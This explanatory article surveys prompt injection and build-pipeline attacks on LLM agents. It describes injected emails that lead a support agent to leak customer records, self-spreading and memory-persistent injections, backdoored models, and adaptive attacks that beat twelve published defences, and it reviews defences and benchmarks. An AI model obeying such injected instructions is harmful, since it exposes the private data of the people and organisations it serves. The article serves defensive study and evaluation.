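# Prompt injection and build-pipeline attacks on AI systems in use

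## How AI systems are connected to data, and how they are built

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. An attacker puts an instruction into material that the model should treat as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. In a build-pipeline attack, the attacker compromises the same software earlier, by tampering with the training data, model files, outside packages or release tools used to build it. Tampering with the supply of ordinary software is an old problem, but prompt injection was only named in 2022. Both attacks now affect the same systems because organisations run language models on their operational data, which includes the mail, tickets, customer files, logs and code they work with every day.

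An agent here is a language model that can call tools and act on the results over several steps. For example, an online retailer's support agent might read incoming mail and tickets, query the customer database and send replies. Definitions vary slightly. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires that the system keep state from one turn to the next and pursue a goal through a plan, both of which the retailer's agent does.

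### One request, from ticket to reply

A customer writes to complain that a retailer charged her twice for a washing machine. A support employee opens the agent and asks it to deal with the newest ticket. The software around the model assembles a text that begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Under these instructions, the agent works for this retailer, answers politely and may confirm a refund only if the database shows a duplicate payment. Descriptions of the available tools come next, one each for reading mail and tickets, querying the database and sending a reply. The employee's request, which developers call the user message, follows them.

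The model cannot open the mailbox itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the arguments. Ordinary program code then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. In the retailer's case, the first tool call is for the ticket. The program fetches it and sends the model the whole conversation again, now with the customer's email at the end. The model emits a second tool call, a database query for payments on her account, and the program runs it and appends the rows. The third tool call contains the text of a reply. The program sends the mail and reports success, the model writes a closing line for the employee, and the loop stops. In Anthropic's interface, the program labels each tool result as such but sends it back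 inside a message of the "user" type, the same type that carries the employee's own request.

All of this text sits in the context window, the single sequence that the model reads before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window includes tool descriptions, messages, tool results and the model's own answers, and holds up to one million tokens (words or fragments of words) for the company's larger models in 2026. Earlier turns stay in the window as the conversation grows, so the customer's email is still there when the model writes the database query, and the database rows are there when it writes the reply.

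The Model Context Protocol is an open standard commonly used to make such connections. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the owner of a data source runs a server that exposes it, and AI applications connect to that server as clients. In July 2026, the protocol's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The directory for Claude alone had more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

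An outsider can put text into the context window of the retailer's agent at several points. The developer controls the system prompt and the employee controls the request, but anyone who knows the support address can send an email and choose its subject line, body and attachments. Database query results include names and delivery addresses that customers typed. If the agent looks things up on the web, whoever runs a page it reads controls that text too. Tool descriptions may also come from outside if the retailer installs someone else's connector, and Chu lists hidden instructions in a malicious server's tool descriptions among the threats to agents. The harm an outsider can do depends on the agent's tools. This agent can read private records and send mail, so if it obeys an outsider's instruction, it could find a record and email it outside the company.

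### How the retailer built it

Several organisations helped build this agent. In guidance endorsed by seven agencies from other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as components of the AI supply chain, any of which may contain a weakness.

The chain starts with a model developer, which trains a model on text, much of it collected from the public web. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. The retailer could rent access to a model over the internet and never hold the weights, in which case it depends on the provider's pipeline as well as its own. Suppose it downloads a free model instead. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a public store of models, holds more than two million of them, and likens this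 supply to the one for software packages. The retailer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on several years of its own answered tickets.

According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a downloaded model tends to include, besides its weights, a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens; adapters, which change the model's behaviour without altering the base weights; and loading scripts. A model repository can include code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model.

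The rest of the agent is ordinary software. The retailer's engineers write the loop that carries out tool calls and use dependencies for much else. Dependencies are outside packages, such as a mail parser or a database driver, that the program downloads and runs as part of itself. They come from public package registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When an engineer changes the code, continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) servers fetch the packages, run the tests and build a new release. The servers then publish the release to the retailer's private registry using a release credential, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions. At deployment, the production machines fetch the newest release and start it, giving it the passwords for the mailbox and the database.

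Each stage of this build pipeline gives an outsider some opening.

| Stage | In the support agent | How an outsider can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text, plus the retailer's old tickets | Publish a page, take over a site that a dataset draws on, or send in tickets |
| Model weights | A free model from a public store | Upload a tampered model or adapter under a plausible name |
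| Packages | Mail parser, database driver, agent framework | Publish a lookalike package, or a malicious version of a real one |
| Source code | The retailer's own repository | Break into the code server, or get a harmful change past review |
| CI/CD | The servers that test and build | Plant software that alters each build |
| Registry and release credential | The store that holds finished releases | Steal the credential and upload a false release |
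| Deployment | The running program and its passwords | Log in with a default or leaked password |

The first row is plausible because publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. NIST, the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. Planting text in the ticket archive is easier still, since customers wrote much of it.

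The later rows have documented cases from before anyone built agents. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply-chain security, gives a real case for most links in the chain. Attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes. At SolarWinds, attackers got into the build platform and left an implant that added malicious behaviour to every build. At Codecov, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a fake file to the location customers downloaded from directly. The event-stream attack happened one step further back, in a dependency. The attacker controlled a harmless-looking package and published a malicious version of it, with no matching change in the public source. This matters for the retailer because every package author also has a pipeline and a release credential,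 and the retailer has probably never dealt with most of those authors.

NIST notes that AI is software and so inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain. AI also adds weaknesses of its own. An engineer can read a change to source code, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* observes that model files are large, opaque and hard to inspect. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that conventional defences are insufficient for data and models, partly because of non-determinism and partly because one model can descend from several others. On that view, checking each file by itself makes little sense.

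### Three attacks on one agent

Prompt injection changes an AI system's input at run time and leaves its weights and program unchanged. An attacker who wants the retailer's customer records might send an email with instructions for the agent to look up another customer and include the record in its reply. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in content that the system fetches and the employee using the system has done nothing unusual. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user, such as a visitor who types into the retailer's public chat window to make the model reveal its system prompt. NIST makes the same distinction and adds that indirect injection often harms the user.

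A poisoning attack changes the model itself. The attacker plants material in the training data, or uploads a model that already contains the flaw, so that the finished agent behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a ticket. The retailer can test the agent for weeks and see nothing wrong if none of its tests contains the phrase. The retailer's own fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either, since researchers have built backdoors that survive it.

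Package compromise changes the code and doesn't have to involve the model. A malicious release of the mail parser can read the database password when the program starts and send it to the attacker before the first ticket arrives. A filter on what the model reads or writes would not see this theft. After an injection, the retailer has to remove the text and undo whatever the agent did with it, while a poisoned model has to be discarded. After a package compromise, the retailer has to rebuild the program from clean parts and change every password the program could access.

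The categories overlap. A model file that runs code when loaded affects the retailer's servers in the same way as a compromised package. If an agent works inside a CI/CD system, an injected instruction can lead to a malicious release.

### Where the terms come from

According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, calling it command injection. The public learned of it in September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate into French a sentence containing an instruction to disregard its directions and produce a taunt. The model produced the taunt. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the independent researcher Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack in which a program pastes a stranger's text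 into a database command and the database executes it. Passing the command and the data to the database separately is a good remedy for SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

Within the week, on 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

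In those early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker instead places text where the model will read it. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker puts the text on a web page for a search to retrieve, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email. They tested the attacks on a mock assistant built on OpenAI models, with tools to run searches, read and send email, look up contacts in an address book and store notes. The tools returned prepared content and had no access to real systems.

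In one of these tests, which resembles the support agent, an incoming email contained instructions for the assistant to read the address book and forward the message, so that the text could spread from one mail assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it followed the injected instructions again. An injection can therefore outlast the conversation in which it arrived if the agent can save text to memory.

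The team also tested real products. They hid instructions in the code of a web page that was open beside Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in one session the chatbot drew out the name of a user posing as a journalist and then urged him to follow a link. Prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them worked when they were hidden in the page. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was affected by instructions in code comments in small examples, but much less so inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed.

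Later work has measured the effect of narrower versions of the same idea. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a seller control only the text about its own product, which a GPT-5 assistant read while advising simulated buyers. Compared with neutral text, the seller's instructions in that text raised the share of buyers who authorised the product in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated buyer. The average gain was 77.4 percentage points in the most susceptible environment and 33.7 in the least. No real buyers took part, so the figures apply only to the benchmark.

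Different kinds of evidence in this field support different claims. An argument from how models work can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. A controlled experiment can measure the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system does what the injected text asks, for particular models on a particular date. NIST warns that such evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time or luck could do. When a researcher discloses a flaw in a product, that establishes that an attack path existed in something people used, but it takes an incident report to establish that an attacker used it. Counts of malicious packages or injected pages depend on who counted and where they looked, and companies that sell protection do much of the counting. Official advice is evidence of what agencies recommend, not of whether it works. Academic surveys also have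 a gap. Chu's covers 116 papers, but its search method systematically left out vendor advisories and talks at hacker conferences.

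## Why a language model cannot be relied on to separate instructions from data

When the retailer's agent opens a ticket, the model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens called role tags mark which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, but they are part of the same sequence, and the model has to learn what they mean during training. Models are also trained to rank these sources, so that the system prompt outranks the user and a tool result counts only as information. This training makes an instruction in an email less likely to change what the agent does. But the model still computes the probability of each next token from the whole sequence, and no rule in the code stops the email from raising the probability of a particular tool call.

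In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning. This fell to 83% when all tags were removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability of user text was only 2%, so the style of the text outweighed its tag. What a probe can read from the activations may differ from what drives the output, but the readings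 did predict behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, the attack after which Willison named prompt injection. Suppose the retailer's website looks up customers by surname. It sends the database a command with a blank for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database fixes the command's structure before filling in the blank, so it treats any surname as a value, even one that contains SQL. The website therefore doesn't need to detect malicious surnames.

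David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or highlight the data for it, but in his view the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between them. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

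David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In a confused deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act on their behalf. For example, a web server that can read every invoice might give any customer any invoice whose number they enter. The programmer can fix that server by making it check who owns the invoice. The support agent is harder to fix because the model infers whom a tool call is for from text that the attacker may have written. David C therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

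Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, find the SQL parallel more useful. They point out that a processor looks up a permission to determine whether memory is executable, rather than guessing from the bytes. They conclude that agents need a similar boundary in ordinary code outside the model. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model, so they disagree little in practice. The SQL analogy misleads developers who expect to find a parameterised prompt, but it is a fair guide to where earlier fixes came from.

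### A formal statement of the attack

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) defines the attack in terms of two tasks. The user gives the agent a task T_u. At step t, the context H_t contains T_u and all earlier actions and observations (tool outputs), and the model draws its next action A_t from a probability distribution π(· | H_t). The attacker has a different task, T_m, and cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request or the weights, but can put text where a tool will fetch it. The agent then receives an altered observation O′_t, which changes its next context to H′_{t+1}, and the model draws the next action from π(· | H′_{t+1}). The attack succeeds if the resulting sequence of actions τ passes a test for the attacker's task, Φ_{T_m}(τ) = 1.

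For the support agent, T_u is to handle the newest ticket, and T_m might be to mail out another customer's record. Both tasks need a database query and a reply, and differ only in the arguments. He et al. call this a data-flow attack and consider it harder to stop than one that needs an extra tool, since the retailer can't remove tools the job requires.

The defence's scope excludes some tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a file, such as when an employee asks it to complete a to-do list. Anyone who can edit the file can then direct the agent without any trick, because the employee has told it to do what the file says. The scope also excludes attacks that produce only text, such as a slanted summary, although those can do harm too.

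### Repeated attempts

If each injected email succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n emails all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and 100 emails, this is about 63%. Anyone can write to the support address at almost no cost, so limiting the success rate to 1% is poor protection. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance to about 9.5%, but 1,000 emails raise it back to about 63%. To keep the risk below 1% over 100 emails, the retailer would need a p of about one in 10,000.

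Real attempts are often not independent. An average success rate of 1% could arise because one retailer in a hundred has a badly configured agent that always obeys, while the others never do. A hundred emails to a randomly chosen retailer would then have only a 1% chance of any success. Resending the same text also gains little if the model responds in nearly the same way each time. But an attacker who learns from each failure raises p and does better than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts may also alert the retailer. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

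A single email can also have several chances to succeed, because it stays in the context and the model processes it again at every later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared injections that arrived at different points in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks. In tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. If each later round were an independent 5.9% chance, three rounds would give a success rate of only about 17%. Either one step affects the next, or the tasks that fetched the injected text early were easier to attack for some other reason, and the figures are consistent with both.

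### Three conditions for data theft

An agent is critically exposed when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" because it makes data theft possible. The support agent meets all three conditions in its ordinary work, since it queries the customer database, reads mail from strangers and sends replies. If it can also open web pages, it has a second way to send data out, because the web address it requests can contain a customer's details.

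Removing any one condition blocks this theft, but not every attack. Ariel Fogel, the security researcher whose talk Poireault reported, warned that attacks have worked with only two of the three present. An attacker may also want something other than data, such as an undeserved refund. That attack requires an agent that reads an email from the attacker and can change a record, but the agent doesn't need to send anything out. Bhattarai and Vu include this case by widening the third condition to any external action, including changes to a database or to stored memory.

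### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several recent papers offer proofs that some kind of perfect defence is impossible. None gives a failure rate for a real product, and their assumptions differ a good deal.

Bhattarai and Vu's argument is the closest to the mechanism described above. They assume that trusted and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream, and that the system tells them apart only by their content and the model's own computation, with no tag verified by a trusted outside component. Their theorem is that some attacker text will then make the model treat untrusted text as an instruction with non-zero probability. They only sketch a proof, in which they assume that an attacker can always cross a learned boundary. The theorem is also weak as a prediction, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible output a non-zero probability.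 It therefore applies equally to a failure rate of one in ten and one in a trillion.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a property that they call semantic-faithful control. A model has it if decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool call never change when someone re-encodes the untrusted text without changing its meaning. They assume that:

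- trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal processing;
- the untrusted text can influence those decisions;
- only a finite amount of training enforces the property.

A message has far more possible encodings than any training set can cover, so training cannot establish that a model will always separate instructions from data. The proof's last step concludes that the model will fail on some input, but this does not follow, since a model may behave correctly on inputs that nobody tested. In the researchers' small experiment, two models refused all five injections, although the wording of their answers changed. The theorem does not cover systems that process untrusted text separately, set hard limits on attention, or have an outside program decide on tool calls.

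The theorem with the most thoroughly checked proof is also one of the narrowest. It comes from *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), which studies wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, and whose results were verified in the proof-checking program Lean. Let f(x) be a continuous score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt x is, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. Assume that the space of prompts is connected (in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Then no continuous wrapper can leave every safe prompt unchanged and also turn every unsafe prompt into a safe one. A continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged any prompt that is a limit of safe prompts. Because the space is connected, at least one such prompt has a score of exactly τ, so the wrapper passes it through even though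 it isn't safe.

A prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless, and the team needs further conditions on how steeply f rises to prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. Real prompts are also discrete strings. For a finite set of prompts, the corresponding result shows only that a complete defence must rewrite two different prompts identically, which a filter does whenever it replaces attacks with a standard message. The main theorem does not cover filters that reject prompts outright, training, new architectures or checks on outputs.

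Other results concern filters in general. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect adversarial prompts. The proof constructs such a model, so it doesn't show that today's products are like this. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume a model that can output any finite string. They prove that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every case. A policy about what a program would do when run can be undecidable. A rule that the support agent may email only the address that opened the ticket is decidable, because a program can compare the two addresses before each message is sent. System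 designs that accept the model's unreliability depend on rules like this one. The decidability theorem sets no lower limit on a guard's average error, and it applies to outputs in general, whether or not anyone attempts an injection.

### Fallible people and better models

People are fooled too. A support clerk may fall for a forged letter, but shops still employ clerks and limit what each can do alone. This is a good argument against demanding perfection from a model. But a clerk who receives a hundred strange emails is likely to become suspicious, whereas an agent may start each ticket with no memory of earlier ones. Many companies can also run the same model, which lets an attacker try texts on a private copy until one works. Practicing on a different model may help much less. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attack program against gpt-oss-20b, and the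 program's texts succeeded in only 1% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Shilov and colleagues describe frontier models as substantially harder to attack than before, though adaptive attacks still succeed. In the arithmetic above, a tenfold fall in p lets the retailer withstand roughly ten times as many emails at the same risk. That helps, but how much depends on how many emails an attacker is willing to send.

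### Marking data inside the model

A more direct approach is to give the model a label for each token that shows its source. The program that assembles the context inserts the mail tool's output itself, so it can label those tokens in a way that the sender of an email cannot forge.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks tokens as instructions or data through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An ordinary model uses the same embedding for a word whether it appears in an instruction or in data. ASIDE rotates each pair of numbers in a data token's embedding by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, without attack examples. They measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either part of the input and checking whether the model followed it only in the instruction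 part. Scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of standard models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another, and all the tests were single exchanges.

Some attacks on ASIDE still succeeded, which suggests that it does not provide the separation that Pant and colleagues' theorem requires, although they cite it as an example. An attacker can't forge the label, but the model still learns from examples how to respond to it, so it follows the label only with some probability.

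Later designs try to strengthen the label's effect. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) suspected that a label added only at the input loses its effect deeper in the network, so they also added it at intermediate layers (*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*). Against attacks that use the model's gradients to find effective text, this cut success rates by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier methods.

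In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) changed attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other tokens in the window, so that the model's own tokens and the user's tokens give much less weight to external ones. They report near-zero attack success on four datasets, with models of up to eight billion parameters. In their training examples, however, only the inserted attack was labelled external, while the document around it counted as permitted. The retailer cannot label an email that way, because it doesn't know which sentences are the attack. If it labels the whole email external, the design also suppresses the customer's complaint.

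Shilov and colleagues address this problem by training a separate gate for each attention head, a unit that carries out attention in parallel with many others. The gate multiplies the attention weight on untrusted tokens by a learned factor between 0 and 1, so the email can still influence some heads while having little effect on others. An attack program that learned by trial and error succeeded in 97% of cases against the unprotected gpt-oss-20b and in at most 10% against the gated version. An attack with full access to the model's weights still succeeded in 50% of cases, though it needed about three times as much computation. The gates can also make an agent less useful. On one benchmark, a gated Llama model completed 18.3% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for the original. When the same team fitted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model largely lost the ability to call tools.

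Some tasks also require an agent to act on outside text. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the agent has to follow instructions that somebody else wrote. The support agent handles similar instructions every day in customers' messages. A customer who writes "please send the replacement to my new address" is making a legitimate request in text that the system labels as data. Whether the retailer should act on it depends on who the customer is and what she is allowed to change, and a label on the tokens does not contain that information.

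## Experiments on how often models obey injected instructions

To measure how often injections work, researchers give an agent an ordinary job and plant a competing instruction in the material it must read. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team lead, while the attacker wants it to send calendar entries to an outside server. The researchers put the attacker's instruction in the body of an email, where a stranger's text would normally appear. The mailbox and calendar are simulated, so no real data leaks. When the agent stops, ordinary code checks whether the calendar entries went out and whether the team lead got the summary.

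Running an agent on many such pairs of tasks gives two scores: the attack success rate, and utility, which is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task. Testers need both because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure utility both on clean data and under attack. They contrast injection with a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model only has to refuse. Refusing is a poor response for the retailer's support agent, because an email that contains an injection may also contain a genuine complaint.

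A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't able to do the attacker's task. Some tests check for this by having the user request the same task directly.

### AgentDojo and its successors

Much of this research uses *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates a bank, a travel booking service, the team-chat program Slack, and an office with email, calendar and file storage. By 2026 it had more than 900 combinations of user task and injection task, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The benchmark's creators described their attacks as relatively simple and suggested adding more sophisticated ones.

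Researchers can no longer learn much from those original attacks. By 2025, simple changes to the prompt could reduce their success rate to 1%, and in 2026 He and colleagues trained small models that obeyed stock injections less than 0.5% of the time. Researchers still use the tasks, but with newer injections.

AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, has longer workflows in shopping, GitHub and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the benchmark also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would fail some of its ordinary tasks.

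### Twelve defences tested again

A static attack uses text written in advance, often copied from earlier research. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the text to beat the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to reach success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

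In their automated attacks, a program proposes several injections, tries them, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites successful injections, as in a genetic algorithm. Another uses reinforcement learning to adjust the attacking model's weights towards whatever worked. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to succeed, and it checked the successful attacks by hand.

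Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, and each failed at least 96% of the time. The results for the other ten follow.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special delimiters to show which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
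| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that serve the user | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a dummy task | Every case tested |
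| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Comparing static and adaptive attacks on the same defence is more useful. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to keep the model focused on it. One injection succeeded by presenting the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete first. Repeating the request didn't help, because the agent still appeared to be working on it.

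Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails the retailer gets a reply at most. The success rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often such a stranger would succeed. But the experiments show that a 1% or 2% success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence of robustness. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments, and recommends adaptive evaluations and continual updates to shared tests.

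People were still better than programs at prompt injection in 2025. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario.

### Training on a ranking of sources

Developers can train a model to rank the system prompt above the user, and both above tool results, by giving it conflicting instructions from these sources and rewarding it for obeying the one with more authority. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy.

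OpenAI's latest results suggest that models learn some parts of the ranking much better than others. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed on one in 10,000 and about one in 35 respectively. A likely reason for the gap is that a direct injection sets one instruction against another of known rank, while an indirect injection requires the model to take facts from a text and ignore any orders in it, as the retailer's agent must do all day. These scores also reflect everything else OpenAI did to the model, so they don't isolate the effect of the ranking.

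StruQ divides the input into only two ranks, prompt and data, and trains the model to respond to data containing an injection as if the injection weren't there. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to write text for the data part that would make the model output a set phrase. The attacker succeeded every time, mostly by imitating a system prompt. This fits the finding of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that a passage's style can outweigh its role tag. But getting a model to print a phrase is easier than getting it to steal a record, so the result doesn't mean that every attempt at data theft would succeed.

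### Training on attacks

Another approach is to collect injections that work and train the model to resist them. Meta SecAlign was trained on pairs of responses, one serving the user and one serving the attacker, to prefer the one that served the user. The attacks in its training data followed templates or were written by hand, which may be why it resisted AgentDojo's stock injections but failed 96% of the time against adaptive ones.

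Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, in which training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the model during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used.

Developers now train one language model to write injections against another and keep those that succeed, a practice known as automated red-teaming. *AutoPI* (2026) lists several such attackers, including RL-Hammer, PISmith and GPT-Red, and observes that most earlier ones aim for a high success rate with few queries, without trying to make the injections varied.

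He and colleagues tested whether training a model on a stronger attacker's attacks makes it better defended. They ran two attack methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 pairs of tasks from AgentDyn. They then trained each model on each collection of successful attacks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took on clean data. In reinforcement learning, it chooses its own actions and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's.

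Finally, they tested each trained model on 40 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. One was static, and the other two repeatedly rewrote the injection over about 250 attempts. The table gives the result for whichever of the three attacks did best, and the share of clean AgentDojo tasks the model completed. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% of the clean tasks and Llama 40.2%.

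| Model and training method | Source of attacks | Attacks collected | Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 54.6% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 60.8% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 6 | 49.5% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | PISmith | 7,132 | 5 | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 | 29.9% |
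| Llama, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 | 25.8% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 6 | 15.5% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | PISmith | 1,783 | 8 | 16.5% |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on 20 November that agents trained on the larger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. That is correct, but two of the three differences are only one and two tasks out of 40. With Llama, the larger set was only about 7% larger. The finding rests mainly on the remaining difference, in which Qwen was hijacked on 19 tasks after training on PISmith's attacks and on 11 after training on RL-Hammer's.

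"Easier to hijack" here means easier than after training on the other collection. As Zorz explains, the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen, so even 19 was an improvement for that model.

He and colleagues blame repetition. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied the measure by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text.

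To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from outside the collection. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have risen as the collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two measurements.

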